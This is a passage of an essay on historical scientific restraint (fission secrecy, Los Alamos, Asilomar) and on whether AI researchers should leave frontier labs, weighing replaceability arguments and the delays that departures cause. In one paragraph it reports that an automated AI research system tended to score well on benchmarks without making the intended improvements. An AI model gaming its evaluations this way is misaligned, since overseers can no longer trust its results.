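In the spring of 1939, a few months before the Second World War, nuclear physicists had to decide whether to trust their rivals. Chemists in Berlin had recently split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, a process called fission. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, wanted every physicist outside the dictatorships to agree not to publish such results.

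### The fission secret

Szilard had been worrying about chain reactions for more than five years. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Senior British physicists disliked secrecy, suspected he wanted money and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

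In New York, Szilard had to win over Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had found that fission does release neutrons, and on 15 March German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back.

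Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had just published the same finding. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, but only to say that he might cable later about secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about the work at Columbia but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

Szilard thought that part of the secret was still worth keeping, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, on which a chain reaction depends. Physicists rushed into print mainly to establish who had been first. Under a scheme that Szilard and his friends worked out, they could still do this by sending their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support,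 and so did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. Like Fermi and Bohr, the French thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. A mistaken news release had also led them to think that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. According to Weart, the paper prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

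The French group's refusal had ended everyone else's restraint, as the iron law predicts. But the French were harder to replace than they thought, because only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. Both they and Fermi had assumed that laboratories everywhere were looking for fission neutrons. The two laboratories could have kept the first result quiet for a while, although German physicists might eventually have found it themselves.

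A second attempt succeeded in 1940. Szilard first withheld his own paper on reactor design. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia work, asked him to keep the figure secret and he did. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned instead to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

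In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. A Berkeley paper that revealed a step towards making plutonium drew protests from as far away as Britain, while France was falling to the German army. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. Ernest Lawrence, a leading Berkeley physicist, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

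A few individuals denied a dangerous rival something it needed, and the rival never made up the loss. But they withheld only their publications. Szilard joined Albert Einstein in 1939 in pressing the American government to support fission research, so the secrecy protected one side's lead in a race he had helped to start. An AI lab that keeps its methods secret while training ever more capable models is doing much the same.

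### Leaving Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In early 1944 he joined James Chadwick's British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb for the Manhattan Project. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then America's allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he expected a nuclear arms race. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave.

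Security officers then showed Chadwick a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could refute it, because the agents had given dates for conversations that never took place, but he had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe. The chief of intelligence conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. A writer in The New York Review of Books, who corresponded with Rotblat until shortly before his death in 2005, reported that officials threatened him with arrest if he told his colleagues. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland and who did not survive the war. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

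OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, an official American history, describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. Colleagues who shared his doubts most often told him they stayed to find out whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. His list of reasons does not include the argument that somebody else would have built the bomb anyway.

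Historians have questioned how freely Rotblat left the project. His biographer Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's account, "but no less noble". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, sets out Brown's argument that the project pushed Rotblat out. French scientists attached to the British team alarmed Groves by wanting to visit Joliot, by then a known Communist, in liberated Paris. Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing everyone who was not British, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his story.

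Whatever his motives, his departure did not stop the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months later. He also could not persuade anyone else to leave, because he had to hide his reasons, and he did not tell the full story in public for 40 years.

### Objecting from inside

Scientists who stayed and objected had no more success. In June 1945 seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government a secret report on the politics of the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not protect itself for long by keeping secrets, buying up uranium or building the most bombs, because Soviet scientists already understood the basic physics and a country that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. It warned that unless governments reached an agreement, an arms race would begin "not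 later than the morning after our first demonstration". It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

Franck and colleagues expected every great power to want an agreement and thought only mistrust could prevent one, a situation game theorists call an assurance game. They believed that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the necessary trust, so they proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Even if an arms race was inevitable, they argued, America should delay its start by keeping the bomb secret while it built up its lead.

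Four scientists who advised the government, including Fermi and Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the idea. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Szilard then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 69 others in Chicago co-signed. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. The military stopped it from spreading at Oak Ridge, a project site in Tennessee. Groves held on to it until August, when an aide to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Few of the signers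 worked on weapons after the war. Some stayed away out of conviction, but many could not get security clearance.

Secrecy did more to weaken these protests than any shortage of scientists willing to object. Franck and Szilard could appeal only to officials who were already committed to the project, and most of the project's workers did not know they were building a bomb. Researchers at AI companies may have to keep technical secrets, but they can tell the public they think the work is dangerous.

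### What Pugwash changed

Rotblat had far more influence after the war. He moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1955 he signed a manifesto against nuclear war issued by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Two years later he helped start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament.

Their best-known achievement concerns missile defence. American scientists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make both sides less safe. The other side would build more missiles to get through them, and in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then face fewer missiles in retaliation. The head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after more private meetings. In a set of slides, Pugwash (2025) credits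 the Soviet scientists with persuading their leaders. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Pugwash has reason to favor this version of events, and its slides also mention the influence of local residents. They objected to the US Army's plan to station nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, and Congress began listening to scientists who said that an enemy could easily defeat the system. Even if the scientists were only one cause among several, two hostile governments gave up most of a weapons system that both could build. This is much better evidence against the iron law than anything that happened at Los Alamos.

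The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1995) announced that Rotblat and the conferences would share that year's Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. In *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995), Rotblat quoted an appeal by Hans Bethe, once a senior physicist at Los Alamos, for scientists everywhere to stop developing weapons of mass destruction. If all of them did so, Rotblat said, "The arms race would be over." That is true, but at Los Alamos only one scientist, Rotblat, had stopped. In 1985 he had admitted that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

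### A pause in biology, and a secret programme

Biologists held back the research itself. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different organisms and copy the resulting recombinant DNA in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. The biochemist Paul Berg had already postponed such an experiment when, in July 1974, he and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off the most worrying kinds of work.

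In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on an experiment's risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

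Nobody overtook the biologists while they waited. But they stopped for only about seven months, and the experiments turned out to be much safer than they had feared, so the pause may not have prevented any harm. The pause also came before there was an industry to resist it. Genentech, the first company built on the new technique, opened in 1976.

Human embryo editing tested a similar norm for longer. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered with the editing tool CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm failed to stop a determined researcher working largely in secret, but his breach did not start a race. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, writes that countries have barely pursued the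 genetic modification of people, although it could make them more competitive and no explicit agreement between them forbids it. However, a government that wanted more capable workers would have to wait about 20 years for them to grow up, while AI can repay an investment much sooner.

The Soviet Union did not match American restraint on biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the two countries signed a convention that banned such weapons but made no provision for inspections. The Soviet government then secretly enlarged its programme, employing tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front organisation called Biopreparat. Its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, a kind of experiment that Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to defer. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk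 killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

The United States could risk being wrong about Soviet compliance because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that expected superintelligent AI to give its owner permanent dominance would have no comparable deterrent. The convention may have kept the world to one large programme instead of two, but it could not remove the danger while one government could cheat undetected.

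### Technologies left alone

Grace thinks that people exaggerate how hard technology is to resist. She lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed or avoided for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and some genetically modified foods. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928. Infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from the mould until 1939.

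She also argues that restraint doesn't require a world government or a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People everywhere avoid eating sand without either, because they know it would do them no good. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, she says, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop most of them.

In one of Grace's simple models of a race, a lab should concentrate on safety even against a rival that puts everything into speed. Grace assumes that the chance of badly aligned AI causing doom is only 7 per cent, and that the lab's safety work is half as useful to the rival as to itself. By giving up the race, the lab gets the likely winner halfway to full safety, which is worth more than its own chance of winning. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion requires the rival to use the research, but if it does, a lab that cannot slow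 its competitors can still make everyone safer.

Grace's research group has looked for evidence in more detail. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three of them:

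- *Geoengineering*: reflecting sunlight back into space might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, which would take experiments.
- *Nuclear power*: safety rules have multiplied the cost of building American plants by ten. Costs had fallen as companies built more plants, but from about 1970 they rose, so limits on construction also slowed improvement of the technology.
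- *Vaccine challenge trials*: deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers did not run the first such covid trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce those norms. Regulators get the blame for an accident but little credit for a benefit, so they tend to be cautious. Scientists have the most influence early on, while a field is small, but a few of them can also undo a norm. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

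People who think that slowing AI would be unwise can also cite these cases, since a society that can resist a technology may still resist the wrong one. Korzekwa considers public support for the present nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken". Grace reports that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year.

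The choice of cases is a further weakness. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates the three cases the group has investigated from a longer list it calls only "plausible", including chlorofluorocarbons, nanotechnology and airships. Because the researchers looked for cases of restraint, their list cannot be used to estimate how often restraint works. An estimate would also need to count failures such as Szilard's first attempt and the biological weapons convention. A few sound examples are still enough to refute the claim that restraint is always futile.

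Korzekwa's greatest doubt is about who stood to profit. Building more nuclear plants would have given the public cleaner air, but no company could have charged for most of that benefit. Pfizer might have gained little from selling its covid vaccine two months earlier. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so the people who would have to hold back would also lose the most by doing so.

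### How AI compares

Physicists and biologists succeeded when a few people controlled something that everyone else in the field needed. Breit had to persuade only a handful of journal editors, and the National Institutes of Health could threaten to withdraw a laboratory's funding. AI has similar bottlenecks, because few companies can train frontier models and they depend on a small number of advanced chip suppliers. However, most of the people at these bottlenecks profit from faster progress, whereas journal editors lost very little by printing a paper late.

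Successful schemes also limited what scientists lost by holding back. Physicists who withheld papers under Breit's scheme kept their claim to be first, and the biologists at Asilomar could soon return to most of their experiments. Szilard suggested paying young physicists for the publications they gave up. A frontier lab that delays a model may permanently lose customers and investors, and no scheme exists to compensate it.

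AI is harder to monitor than most of these technologies. Anyone could see a forbidden paper in a journal, and satellites could photograph missile sites, while the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years in ordinary-looking laboratories. AI falls between these cases because a large data centre is easy to find, but Korzekwa points out that outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is training a new model or updating a search engine.

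The timing is also worse than it was for the biologists. Berg and his colleagues acted before anyone had built a business or a long career on recombinant DNA, whereas thousands of researchers and some of the world's largest companies are already committed to AI. But the danger of AI is much more widely recognized than the one Szilard saw in 1939. He could not convince Fermi, the leading physicist in his own building, while the heads of several frontier labs have publicly accepted that AI could cause human extinction. They still disagree, as Szilard and Fermi did, about whether a cautious person should act on a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

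Korzekwa's most worrying comparison is between nuclear waste and AI. The risk from nuclear waste grows roughly with the number of power plants, so building half as many leaves about half the risk. But if one very capable AI system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping most AI projects would not be enough. Slowing all of them could still help by giving researchers more time to work on alignment. American physicists needed to keep their secret only until the end of the war, but nobody knows how long a delay alignment would require.

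## If someone else will do the work anyway, does leaving make a difference?

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab delays it only until it finds someone who can do the job as well. Hinton consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work, and a researcher who is deciding whether to stay can turn the same thought into an argument:

1. If I leave, the lab will soon hire someone who does the same work just as well.
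2. The lab will therefore build the same systems at about the same time, with the same risks.
3. Doing a job is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to stay.

This replaceability argument fails if labs struggle to replace people, or if leaving does more than remove one worker. It also fails if taking part in a harmful project is wrong even when the project would continue without you. Philosophers were debating the argument fifty years ago in the case of scientists who worked on weapons.

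### The weapons scientist's excuse

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist wishes the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else would do it anyway. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else is always willing to do it. Yet he thinks the argument is very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he is inclined to do.

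Glover separates the argument that someone else will do the work anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They begin to have moral doubts, so the following week each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it.

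People make the bandits' mistake about AI too. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 people wrote papers for a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only one part in 6,000. The adviser argued that the safety benefits of what that researcher learned would probably be larger. That comparison is legitimate only if the small share isn't treated as zero.

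The example of the bandits and the beans does not refute the claim that someone else will take the job. If another bandit were waiting to replace anyone who dropped out, the villagers would still lose their lunch. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help either. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that the question has to describe the whole situation. It becomes "what if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?", and the answer is still that nothing would change.

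Glover also rejects an appeal to fairness. He says that someone who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for others, unlike someone who stops helping to push a car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on his paper, replies that unfairness may be bad even if it adds to no one's burden. A researcher who wants the race to slow down but keeps a large salary while colleagues give up theirs is open to the criticism of being unfair.

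Glover finds a better answer in the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns the job down on principle can look for more useful research, which whoever takes the job instead might not have done. Refusing also makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly must deceive their employer every day, and may become less honest outside work too.

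Some side effects build on themselves. Glover calls these spirals and gives the example of a falling currency, where each person who stops buying it lowers the next person's confidence. There may be a similar spiral among researchers. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) says he had planned to explain his decision to leave in detail at some point, but spoke up sooner because his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned publicly that week.

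Glover admits that side effects do not always settle the matter. A little-known scientist with a large family and hardly any chance of other work might be right to take the weapons job.

### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has recently finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find a job. His wife works to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such objections and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges an action by how much happiness it produces overall, would tell George to accept.

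Williams thinks that would be wrong. On the utilitarian view, George is responsible for whatever the zealous chemist does after a refusal, because he could have prevented it. Williams calls this negative responsibility and objects that it lets other people's plans determine what George must do. If George has built his life around certain convictions, Williams argues, it is absurd to expect him to set them aside because somebody else wants the job. He calls this demand an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the link between people's deepest convictions and their actions.

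Williams does not think integrity always comes first. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one. Williams suspects Jim should accept. But if Jim refuses, the soldiers are still the ones who kill the captives. Williams writes that a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". The same reply applies to executives who say their rivals leave them no choice.

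Glover answers that others may suffer when people keep their own hands clean. He recalls an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire, but when other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover also doubts that people always lose their integrity when they set aside a strong moral feeling. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may consider their medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was excessive.

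Safety researchers at AI companies often see themselves in George's position. Many of those Benton knows feel that they can either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. But those who stay to keep such people out of the job sometimes reason as if they were Jim. Jim knows exactly how many people will live if he accepts, while a researcher can only guess what a successor would do differently. That uncertainty weakens the reason to do something one believes is wrong. 80,000 Hours similarly sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would do it anyway.

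Williams also distrusts appeals to side effects like Glover's. He thinks utilitarians often rely on implausible side effects to reach a respectable answer, and that George is too obscure for his example to influence anyone. Researchers at frontier labs are less obscure, and their resignations can make international news. Integrity can justify leaving without showing that it does any good, but someone who resigns because AI might kill everyone presumably also wants to reduce that risk.

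### How much time a lab loses

Suppose a researcher who supplies 0.1 per cent of a lab's output leaves. The post stays empty for three months, and then the lab fills it with someone 90 per cent as productive. Over two years, the lab loses three months of the researcher's work and a tenth of the remaining 21 months' work, or 5.1 months in all. Since the researcher supplied 0.1 per cent of the output, this sets the lab back by 0.1 per cent of 5.1 months, which is just under four hours.

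| Who leaves | Share of output | Delay with a successor after three months | Delay with no successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary researcher | 0.1% | under 4 hours | about 18 hours |
| One leading researcher | 2% | about 3 days | about 15 days |
| Fifty ordinary researchers | 5% | about 8 days | about 37 days |

These invented figures are based on the assumption that a lab's progress is proportional to the work its researchers do. A lab that is short of computing power rather than people will lose less progress. If all fifty leave one team at once, the lab will probably lose more, because they take with them knowledge that no single newcomer can replace.

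As with the beans, four hours could still matter if the total harm is large enough. If the lab's work over those two years adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, and the added risk is proportional to the work done, one ordinary departure lowers the risk by about two in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 17,000 lives.

This estimate is weakest where it links one lab's work to the world's risk. Delaying one lab may hardly reduce the danger if its rivals continue at full speed. The delay could even increase the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leading team that knows its rivals' strength takes fewer precautions as its lead narrows.

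The calculation also ignores where the successor comes from. A lab that hires from a rival leaves a vacancy there, which the rival may fill by hiring from a third lab. If no new talent enters the industry, the labs together lose as much as if nobody had filled the original post. Hiring from outside the industry can take people from other institutions. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that labs are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

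What the leaver does next matters just as much. According to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. OpenAI lost a researcher and Anthropic gained him, so the move did nothing to slow the industry as a whole. Benton, by contrast, went to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Liu's *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (2026) reports that Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also went to METR and turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

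One person counts for more in a small organisation. Someone who did 0.1 per cent of a lab's work might do 2 per cent of the work at an evaluator with fifty researchers. But the replaceability argument applies to good jobs as well as harmful ones. If the evaluator could have hired someone almost as able, the newcomer adds only the difference between what the two would have contributed.

Finally, the calculation leaves out what a departing researcher says in public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon announced his resignation. Chief executives' calls for a slowdown also contributed to the surge. But the effect of Coxon's warning, whatever its size, did not depend on how quickly Anthropic could fill his job.

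### How scarce good researchers are

Labs behave as if their best people were very hard to replace. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, reports that two of DeepMind's best-known researchers announced within days of each other that they were joining rivals. Noam Shazeer, who helped build Google's early chatbot LaMDA, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. Google's shares fell by more than 5 per cent the following Monday.

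Google had tried hard to keep such people. In 2024 it brought Shazeer back from Character.ai, a start-up he had co-founded, in a deal that included a reported $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology. It also gave top researchers stock options that vested unusually early, because companies such as Meta were offering very large pay packages. A company that could find someone 90 per cent as good within three months would have little reason to spend so much.

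These prices overstate how much work a lab loses, though. Google paid the $2.7 billion for technology as well as for Shazeer's return, and part of a star researcher's value to a lab is in keeping them from its rivals. The fall in the share price reflects investors' view of Google's prospects, which may have little to do with how much its research depended on two people.

DeepMind's position in the race is even weaker evidence that individuals are irreplaceable. In June 2026 its top models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, and it was releasing major models more slowly than Anthropic. But Kahn reports that it had fallen behind before Shazeer and Jumper left. Current and former employees described its culture as bureaucratic and reluctant to take risks. Shazeer had left Google once before, frustrated that it was slow to turn LaMDA into a product. The company's slowness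 may have been a cause of the departures at least as much as a result of them.

There is much less evidence about ordinary researchers. 80,000 Hours argues that a person who gets a job offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest labs are short of talent. A shortage would undermine the replaceability argument, which depends on a lab having a fixed number of posts and plenty of people to fill them. A lab that hires every good researcher it can find would have hired the successor anyway, so a departure leaves it one person short. In that case, the last column of the table is the better guide, and the lab loses about 18 hours instead of four when an ordinary researcher leaves.

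That is still less than a day. Star researchers are scarce, so one who leaves can slow a lab somewhat, but most researchers who leave on their own will have more effect through what they say and what they do next.

### If AI does more of the research

Automation could make each researcher easier to replace. Kahn describes a system, built by the company Recursive Superintelligence, that proposes ways to improve AI models, designs and runs experiments to test them, and keeps what works. It set records on three benchmarks. On one, it cut the processing time of basic computing routines by 18 per cent across 235 tasks. It also tended to find ways to score well without making the intended improvements. Much of AI research lacks the clear goals and quick, measurable results that these tasks had.

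If AI agents could do half of a departing researcher's work while the post was empty, and could help the successor reach 95 per cent of the researcher's output, the lab would lose about 2.6 months of that researcher's work over two years instead of 5.1. The delay would fall from nearly four hours to less than two.

But the researchers who remain may become more important. According to Huxiu, researchers still have to give AI systems ideas and point them in the right direction. If a lab came to rely on a hundred people for this, each responsible for 1 per cent of its output, one departure would delay it by about a day and a half, even if a successor started after three months. Which effect is larger will depend on whether AI learns to choose good research questions as well as it already carries out experiments. If it does, researchers will eventually lose most of their power to slow a lab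 by leaving, so those who want to do so have a reason to leave soon.

Fewer human researchers would also mean fewer potential witnesses. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems, or set off an extremely rapid improvement in AI, without the public knowing. Companies now have to show their most advanced work to many employees, any of whom might object. A lab that automated most of its research could keep that work within a much smaller group.

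### Safety researchers and everyone else

The replaceability argument has opposite implications for people who make AI more capable and people who try to make it safe. If capabilities researchers think the race is dangerous, the work their lab loses when they leave is a benefit. Being easy to replace makes that benefit smaller, but it doesn't give them a reason to stay. When safety researchers leave, the lost work is a harm, so the harder they are to replace, the stronger their reason to stay.

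People can justify keeping their jobs by claiming either that they are replaceable or that they aren't. A capabilities researcher can say they may as well stay because someone else would do the work, while a safety researcher can say they must stay because nobody else would. Both may be right, but their high salaries also give them a reason to believe these arguments.

In advice it last substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security at frontier labs, even at a lab that is making things more dangerous overall. It advises people to avoid most other jobs at these companies, from training larger models to sales and communications, unless they have great confidence in the company's leadership, because these jobs mainly help the company succeed and speed up the race. It also discloses that the co-founder of its largest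 funder is married to Anthropic's president, which could bias its advice about working there.

The line between safety and capabilities work is not always clear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says experts disagree about which work does. It also notes that some people think nobody should speed up AI at all until there is a plan to make it safe. They would reject a job that sped up AI even if it also improved safety.

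The best reason for safety researchers to stay is that they can study more powerful models than outsiders can, with more computing power and better information. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that talented colleagues and mentors at labs help people do better work. Researchers who stay may also be able to influence what the company does. If everyone who worries about extinction leaves, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release will be those who worry least. A successor might match a departing researcher's technical output but be less willing to object.

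It is hard to tell how much influence worried employees have. Huxiu summarises interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom said managers listened earnestly, promised change and did nothing. People who felt they had influence were less likely to leave, so former employees probably give too bleak a picture. Yet even 80,000 Hours, which encourages some people to join labs, says that hoping to change a company's culture or decisions should not be a big reason to take a job there. It thinks internal complaints and resignations will often make no difference and may backfire.

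In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) argues for leaving. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but says safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and focus on making their own work as safe as they can. Bengio recognises this temptation because for years he played down the risks of his own research so he could keep doing work he loved.

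Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. In his letter, he tells lab researchers that LawZero lacks time and people like them. The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026. His interest in recruiting does not make him wrong about the labs, and the money makes his advice easier to follow because researchers can leave and still do research.

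Researchers who leave do not always lose access to the models, either. Liu reports that METR has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that let it test their most powerful internal models and read the models' full written reasoning. A safety researcher who leaves one of these companies for METR gives up a say in the company's decisions but can still examine its models for as long as the company allows it.

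Employees can sometimes also speak publicly without leaving. After Coxon resigned, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). A safety researcher who can do useful work, speak honestly and see some effect on the company's decisions has a good case for staying. The case is much weaker for a capabilities researcher who believes the work is dangerous and stays only because someone else would do it.

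Researchers may find it hard to judge their own case after a few years among colleagues who believe in the company. 80,000 Hours warns that people can come to take the risks less seriously because of those around them, and that high pay can keep them in a job after they think they should leave. It advises anyone who joins a lab to keep some savings and some friends outside it, and to ask themselves constantly whether they could still quit.

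## What does it cost to leave a lab and speak?

Frontier labs pay their researchers largely in shares, so savings outside the company matter. Anyone who resigns gives up future pay, and a researcher who also warns the public may risk pay already earned. Contracts can limit what researchers may say.

### How shares and contracts bind an employee

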